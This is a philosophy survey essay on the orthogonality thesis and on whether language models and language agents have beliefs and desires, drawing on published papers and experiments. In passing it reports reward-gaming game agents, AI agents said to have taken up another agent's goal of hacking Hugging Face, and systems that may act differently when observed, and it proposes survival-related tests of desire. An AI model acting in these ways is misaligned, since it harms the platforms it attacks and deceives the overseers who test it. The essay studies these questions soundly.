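Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. His first premise is that a search for good plans can serve any goal, such as making paperclips or counting the grains of sand on a beach. Intelligence and goals can then vary independently unless being intelligent requires an agent to have certain goals. Moral knowledge is the obvious candidate for such a requirement, since a sufficiently intelligent agent might have to learn what is good and have to be motivated by that belief. Such a belief would be a besire, a single state that is both a belief and a desire, and the Humean theory of motivation rules out besires.

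Bostrom does not rest his thesis on Hume, so it does not depend on ruling out besires, which has proved hard. Even if some beliefs motivate by themselves, an agent could have standing desires strong enough to override them. It could also be extremely intelligent and never acquire the motivating beliefs, because it lacked whatever moral insight requires. Or its makers could build it so differently from us that nothing in it corresponds to a belief or a desire. To show how an agent could plan well without being rational in a fuller sense, Bostrom borrows a character from Derek Parfit who cares about his future pains except those on Tuesdays. This man prefers agony next Tuesday to the mildest pain on Wednesday. Parfit thinks him irrational, but he could still be superb at planning.

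The appeal to overriding desires works only if moral beliefs motivate weakly enough for other desires to outweigh them. The appeal to missing moral insight is more promising, though an AI that has to predict people would need to know a great deal about their morals. A defender can answer that an anthropologist may know exactly what a community forbids without thinking any of it wrong. The appeal to an alien mind avoids the debate about belief and desire, but we then need another account of what it means for such a mind to have a goal.

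### Moral truths that motivate

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, lists three assumptions that the moral objection requires: there are objective moral truths (moral realism), any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them (moral cognitivism), and knowing them compels the agent to act on them (moral internalism). Philosophers dispute all three, and Häggström calls the combination the Moral Realism Tall Order. Even if all three are true, humans might not be safe. If pleasure is all that matters, an AI might have strong moral reasons to replace people with matter arranged to feel as much pleasure as possible. *What might superintelligences value?* (Oxford University Press) raises a similar worry about the Kantian view that greater knowledge would make the desires of all rational beings converge, since those beings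 might agree on a purpose to which humans are irrelevant.

Häggström was replying to Müller and Cannon, who had argued that a superintelligent AI could reason about ethics and would therefore give up a goal like making paperclips. He answers that an AI with this goal would judge any new goal by how many paperclips would result from adopting it, and so would almost always keep the one it had. He admits this is partly circular, because it assumes an AI can have a stable final goal of that kind, which someone who believes in the Tall Order denies.

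In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung (2024) grants for the sake of argument that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something is motivated to do it. He takes this to be a rule about what counts as a moral judgement. Those who accept it can still admit that a professor of ethics might give excellent moral advice and be completely unmoved by it, but they will deny that the professor's judgements are sincere. Dung calls it "not comforting" that they would have to say the same about a superintelligence that called killing wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips.

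His reply does not refute the stronger view that understanding a moral truth changes what an agent wants. On that view, an AI that is unmoved by a moral truth has missed something, and it might be less intelligent than we supposed. But on Bostrom's definition, missing it makes the AI less intelligent only if it also makes the AI worse at predicting or planning, and critics of the thesis would need to show that it does.

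### Possible goals and likely goals

Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* argues that any such combination is possible. If aliens paid a very intelligent agent to make paperclips, it could work out how to do so. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake should be able to do at least as well. The argument fails only if wanting paperclips for their own sake requires a defect that would also make the agent less capable, such as an inability to notice that they are pointless.

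None of this shows which goals training will produce. Bostrom notes that it may be hard to give a superintelligence a chosen goal, even if a superintelligence could have that goal. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) interprets his thesis as a warning that training a very capable system doesn't guarantee that it will have any particular goal. A critic can accept that warning and still think some goals are much more likely than others. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* objects that one defence of the thesis argues only against a stronger claim than critics need, namely that all superintelligences designed by humans would end up with one of a small set of goals. Häggström reports Stuart Armstrong's suggestion that if an AI revises its goals over time, there may be many goals it could settle on, only one, or some number in between.

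Dung offers some evidence from training, where developers can get a system to do very well by almost any reward function, including a foolish one. Some game-playing systems, for example, have learned to collect points by going round in circles. He leaves open whether so many different reward functions could also train a system to solve a wide range of complex real-world tasks. Levine adds that a system trained to maximise a reward often does not adopt that reward as its goal, especially in new surroundings. Dung's examples therefore show that skill is largely independent of the reward function, which is not quite the same as being independent of the system's goals.

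Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that intelligence and values are not independent in living things, because they evolved together. An animal's values direct its attention to relevant things, such as food and danger, and it ignores most of the rest. Without such a filter, any agent would have too many possibilities to consider. In chess, for example, about 30 available moves at each of 60 turns would allow 30^60 possible games, or about 4 × 10^88. Heylighen concludes that a single rigid goal such as making paperclips could not govern all the decisions of a flexible intelligence. He also thinks that language models absorb human values from the text they learn from, and so would never suggest feeding people into a paperclip factory.

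Heylighen makes a good case that an intelligent agent needs some values to direct its attention, but they don't have to be humane ones. AlphaZero copes with the huge number of possible games by learning which positions are promising, judged only by the chance of winning. His point about language models concerns training, and recent events count against it. Levine reports that in July 2026 hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, after another AI agent supplied that goal.

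Heylighen adds that an animal has no separate module for its values. The same may be true of a neural network, but the orthogonality thesis doesn't require a separate module. Equally clever people have very different goals, whether or not the brain has a region devoted to goals. A separate module would matter to developers, because they could read or replace a network's goals without changing its knowledge. This is easy with the expected-utility formula, where we can replace the utility function U with another. But ordinary training adjusts weights throughout a network, and nothing confines the effect of a new fact to the weights that help the network predict. Training meant only to correct a network's mistakes about the world may therefore change its goals as well.

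## Whether large language models have desires

A large language model begins as a base model, which is trained to predict text. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the network's weights to make the actual next token more probable. The model has to change when its predictions differ from the training text, much as the detective's list has to change when it differs from the shopping basket.

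Developers then usually train the model by reward. The model writes whole responses, people or programs score them, and the training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The model no longer has an existing text to match, but the network is still what changes when a response scores badly, so this is not a switch to world-to-mind fit. To find the direction of fit of the states that training produces, we have to look at what the finished model does when the world differs from what those states represent.

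### The handshake robot

One robot designed to shake hands has a prior, an initial expectation of how a handshake goes, and a single parameter that sets how much it revises this prior during the handshake. If the parameter is high, the robot adapts completely and its handshake is weak, and if it is low, the robot keeps its prior and forces the other person's hand to match. The same representation can therefore have either direction of fit, or some of each at settings in between.

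But the parameter controls both whether the prior survives contrary evidence and whether the robot acts to make the prior true, and either can happen without the other. If we disconnected the motors, a robot with a low setting would just have an expectation that resists evidence, like Fred, who is sure it won't rain but does nothing to prevent rain.

A base model has mostly mind-to-world fit, although its predictions can make themselves true, because each token it generates becomes part of the text from which it predicts the next one. If it predicts that a character will apologise, it will probably write the apology. That alone doesn't give it a desire for an apology. A speaker's belief that her talk will go well can also help the talk go well, but this doesn't make the belief a desire. If we replace the apology with an insult, a pure predictor will continue with whatever usually follows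 such an insult, and will return to the apology only if one usually follows.

Chat models are harder to classify. When a chat model refuses to discuss certain topics, we could say that it wants the assistant, the character it writes as, to avoid them. We could also say that it has a strong prior that the assistant never discusses them. On one view these descriptions are equivalent, because both predict the refusals.

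An expectation that the assistant will avoid a forbidden topic and a desire to avoid it would lead to different behaviour in other circumstances. Suppose we give the model a long and convincing record of the assistant discussing the topic. The expectation should weaken, because the record is evidence against it, while a desire should persist, as Smith's test requires. We could also block the usual refusals, for example with a filter that deletes them. A system that wants to avoid the topic should then find another way, such as changing the subject. *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* describes this kind of wanting in chess, where a program that wins however its opponent moves is reliably steering the board towards checkmate.

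Neither test is decisive by itself. The model might conclude from the record that its developers now allow the topic, which could change what it wants. And a model that predicts a stubborn character will write new evasions because a stubborn character would. A more informative test would combine the two by giving the model evidence that the assistant always gives up after one blocked refusal. A predictor should then give up too, while a system that wants to avoid the topic should keep trying.

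### Goals from training by reward

Butlin (2022) argues in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* that whether a system has goals depends on how it learned. The image classifier AlexNet learned to sort pictures into 1,000 categories through supervised learning, in which the training procedure supplies the correct label after each answer. Its answers had no effect on which picture came next, so it could not learn to give one answer for the sake of a later one.

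In reinforcement learning, a system's outputs affect its later inputs, and it learns from a reward instead of a correct answer. DQN, which learned to play Atari games this way, estimates the total reward Q(s, a) it can expect if it takes action a in state s. After each action it adjusts the estimate in the direction of the error

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

R is the immediate reward, γ discounts later rewards, and Q(s′, a′) is DQN's estimate of the future reward from its most promising next move. Suppose that opening a door scores nothing but leads to a room where this estimate is 10 points. If γ is 0.9 and DQN's estimate for opening the door is 0, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9, so the estimate for opening the door rises. DQN will learn to open the door because of the points that follow. Butlin holds that systems have goals, and count as agents, only if they learn to choose outputs because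 of what those outputs lead to.

A base model does not meet this condition, because its outputs in training never affect its later inputs. Training by reward can change that. *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, a set of course slides on Butlin's later work, reports that he counts chatbots trained this way as agents, with the reservation that the training scores replies to single prompts rather than whole conversations.

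Suppose someone uses supervised learning to train a second network to copy every move DQN would make. Butlin denies that the copy is an agent, because its training was never sensitive to what the moves lead to. A dispositional account provides no way to distinguish the two. On Butlin's normative account, the "ought" comes from a history of learning, which sets a standard of success much as natural selection gives the heart its function. But someone predicting the copy's next move can safely treat it as having DQN's goals. Butlin also says he is not describing what it is for a person to have a goal in mind.

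It is hard to say which part of DQN is its goal, because its Q-values are forecasts of reward that it corrects when they are wrong, but they also determine what it does. This resembles Gregory's view that a desire is a belief about one's reasons. Butlin (2023) argues in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* that other reinforcement learners, which search ahead using a separate world model, can act for reasons. One of these, R-Max, has a table of where each action leads and another of how much reward each state brings. Both tables are estimates that it learns from experience. Reward is its goal because of a separate rule, which is to choose the action with the highest expected total reward.

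### Aims written in English

Language agents often store their aims as text. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, argue that these agents have beliefs and desires on most leading theories. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues filled with language agents. Each agent starts with an English description of its job, relationships and goals. A program records what the agent observes and has a language model pick out the important memories, draw general conclusions from them and write a plan for the day. One agent, whose goal was to plan a Valentine's Day party, invited the other residents, asked what activities they would like and used their answers in its plans.

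Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini identify an agent's belief that P with a stored sentence that states P, and its desire that P with a stored sentence of the form "You desire that P". On Robert Stalnaker's dispositional theory, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. The party-planning agent has this disposition. Interpretationists such as Daniel Dennett attribute desires wherever doing so predicts behaviour well, and the agent's many conversations are hard to explain without mentioning the party. For Jerry Fodor, beliefs and desires must be states that have meaning, cause behaviour and largely follow the generalisations of everyday psychology, and the stored sentences seem to meet these conditions. The main theories that do not support attributing desires to the agent are those that tie desire to conscious pleasure or to the details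 of human cognition.

A line in an agent's file is a desire because of how the system uses it, not because it begins with "You desire that". In ordinary English, those words introduce a statement about the agent, which could be false. Suppose the file contains "There will be a party on Valentine's Day", and the agent discovers that nobody has arranged one. The line was working as a belief if the agent deletes it, and as a desire if the agent starts inviting people. If a program treated every "You desire" line as something to prevent, those lines would be aversions, even though their wording was the same.

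The language model inside the agent may not share the agent's desire. The program effectively prompts the model to predict what a character with this history and these aims would do next, and the model can do this well without wanting a party. The agent as a whole can then have a state with world-to-mind fit even if the model has only states with mind-to-world fit. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) uses the term "Cartesian agency" for this combination of a predictive core with an engineered control program, and contrasts it with the brain, where prediction is a by-product of control. The division makes agents easier to govern but creates a bottleneck between the model and the program. Developers can edit a stored aim more easily than a network's weights, but the stored aims may not be the agent's only goals, because the model can bring tendencies from training, such as refusing some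 requests.

Butlin replied to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini in *The agency in language agents* (2024). According to *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, he accepts that Smallville's residents are agents that represent goals, but denies that representing a goal is enough for desire. He uses Warren Quinn's example of Radioman, who is in a state that makes him turn on any radio he sees, although he sees no value in doing so and the state is unrelated to his other concerns. This state passes Smith's test, since it persists while a radio is off and disposes him to turn it on. If Radioman has no real desire for radios to be on, world-to-mind fit is not enough for desire.

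Butlin adds two conditions. First, the agent must use its goal in practical reasoning, so that its way of choosing actions has the function of serving the goal. It is an open question whether language models acquire this function in training or only imitate people who reason this way. Second, the agent must acquire and revise its desires through processes that tend to make them coherent, as when frustration leads someone to give up one of two incompatible aims. The Smallville agents fail this condition because their designers fixed their goals, and they reflect only on their memories.

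This last condition seems too strong. A newborn wants milk without acquiring that want through any such process. Butlin could reply that the baby has a drive rather than a desire, since the PhilPeople abstract for his *Why Hunger is not a Desire* draws that distinction. But hunger still moves people to eat, so desire in this narrow sense can't be what the Humean theory says all motivation requires. Butlin's condition may be a better guide to which desires matter morally, the question Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini were asking.

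### Experiments on preferences and beliefs

Mazeika and colleagues asked language models about hypothetical states of the world and tried to summarise their choices with a utility function. Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, describes this method and a later study by Ren and colleagues that builds on it. Ren and colleagues showed models pairs of conversations, presented as if the model had taken part in them, and asked which had made it "more happy / less sad". They gave each conversation a mean utility μ and a standard deviation σ. In a standard model of this kind, the chance of choosing A over B is

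Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If A has a mean of 1, B has a mean of 0 and both standard deviations are 1, the model should choose A about 76% of the time.

Across 56 models, the choices were reasonably coherent, and more so in larger models. In twelve open-weight models, simple classifiers using the models' internal activations predicted the choices with 82.9% accuracy, compared with 84.6% for utilities fitted to the choices. When Ren and colleagues instead asked models to rate each conversation from 1 to 7, the ratings correlated with the choices at only 0.47 on average.

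Coherent choices don't establish world-to-mind fit. A wine judge can rank fifty wines consistently without wanting to drink any of them, because her ranking expresses beliefs about their quality. Williams similarly argues that the states behind the models' answers could be preferences, judgements of value or beliefs about how a character feels. A model would give better evidence of desire if it worked to get the option it ranked higher and found another way when something blocked it.

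Williams also separates desires from pleasant and unpleasant states. Someone can strongly want a thing, get it and feel little pleasure, as may happen in some addictions. He discusses an experiment in which Han and colleagues used rewards to train a small model to get through a maze. They found a direction in its internal activations that distinguished success from failure, both in the maze and on unrelated problems. When they pushed the activations towards failure, the model backtracked and refused more often and reported less confidence in its answers. Han and colleagues interpret the direction as an estimate of how well the system is doing relative to its goals. If they are right, the direction has mind-to-world fit, because it should change to match how well the system is doing. It would be evidence that the model has goals, but would not be a goal itself.

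Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether language models behave as if they have beliefs. They used 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a game with hidden roles, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Each model gave 16 answers per case, of which three were judgements of probability and thirteen were decisions. Smolin and Wilder used some of the answers to infer a single number z between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief, and then used z to predict the others. For a yes-or-no decision a, they assumed that

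logit Pr(a = 1 | z) = α + β logit(z)

where logit(p) is log(p/(1 − p)) and β is positive, so a higher z always makes "yes" more likely. For highly capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order roughly 80% to 95% of the time. They were much less accurate for weaker models.

The decisions came with different payoffs. A bet that wins 4 points if an event happens and loses 1 if it doesn't is worth taking when the event's probability is above 20%. If the bet wins only 2 points, the probability must be above 33.3%. A model that believes the event has a 25% probability should therefore take the first bet and refuse the second. Smolin and Wilder also presented the same choices as probability thresholds and as penalties for errors. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of three models they examined closely, came nearest to switching between refusing and accepting at the right probability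 under all three descriptions, while the weaker models' thresholds often depended on the wording.

This is good evidence that capable models have states that work like beliefs, since one estimate supports different actions as the payoffs change. The prompts supplied the payoffs, so the experiment mostly avoids the problem with the two umbrella carriers, who made the same choice despite having different beliefs and goals. For the same reason, it doesn't show what the models want. The estimates could also differ between conversations. In two models, about half the variation in a model's probabilities for a single case depended on which line of reasoning it had already written.

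### Finding a content inside a model

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) proposes looking inside AI systems for attitudes as well as contents. He imagines a "thought log" that might record a chess program's goal of winning, its judgement that a queen move has an 80% chance of winning, and its resulting goal of making that move. If researchers found only that a system represented a war, they would not know whether it believed a war had begun or had the goal of starting one.

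Most current methods are better at finding what a model represents than at telling whether the representation is a belief or a goal. A probe is a classifier that researchers train on a network's activations, for example to tell whether there is a black tile on square e4 in the board game Othello. When researchers changed the activations to represent a white tile there, the network chose moves that fit the change. This suggests that it was using the representation as a belief about the board. But to train such a probe, researchers have to know which statements are true, and Chalmers sees no obvious way to extend the method to goals without independent information about what the goals are. Another method finds features that correspond to concepts. When researchers amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, the model talked obsessively about the bridge, but this doesn't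 show what it believed about the bridge or what it wanted.

Chalmers distinguishes two kinds of theory about what a state represents. In one, this depends on what the state correlates with, and in the other, on how the system uses it. Looking at use is the more promising way to tell beliefs from desires. Suppose a robot has to close up a building, and researchers strengthen its representation of the back door being locked. If the representation is a belief, the robot will skip that door, but if it is a goal, the robot will go and lock it.

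In that test, researchers have to watch what the robot does. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that internal evidence is not enough even to identify a belief. For example, a lawyer may accept that her client is innocent for the purposes of a trial without believing it. Her acceptance guides what she says and has to fit with her other claims, so a probe might not distinguish it from a belief. To tell them apart, we would have to see whether her attitude changes with the evidence or with what is at stake. Friedman and Duede recommend testing language models in the same way, by varying their instructions, tools and conversations. To test for desire, they suggest giving a system options that affect its survival and seeing what it chooses. They acknowledge that behaviour can also mislead, because a system may act differently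 when it detects that someone is observing it.

Friedman and Duede also discuss Williams's view that intentions have the function of making the world match their content. Williams argues that some internal states of language models plausibly have this function, but doubts that they involve the commitment of a human intention. In one experiment, a model writing a rhyming couplet had apparently settled on "hat" as its last word, but "cat" was still influencing what it wrote. Friedman and Duede reply that people also keep a backup plan in mind when they act. A further experiment could prevent the model from using "hat". If it then rewrote the line to end in "cat", that would suggest that its goal was the rhyme rather than the particular word.
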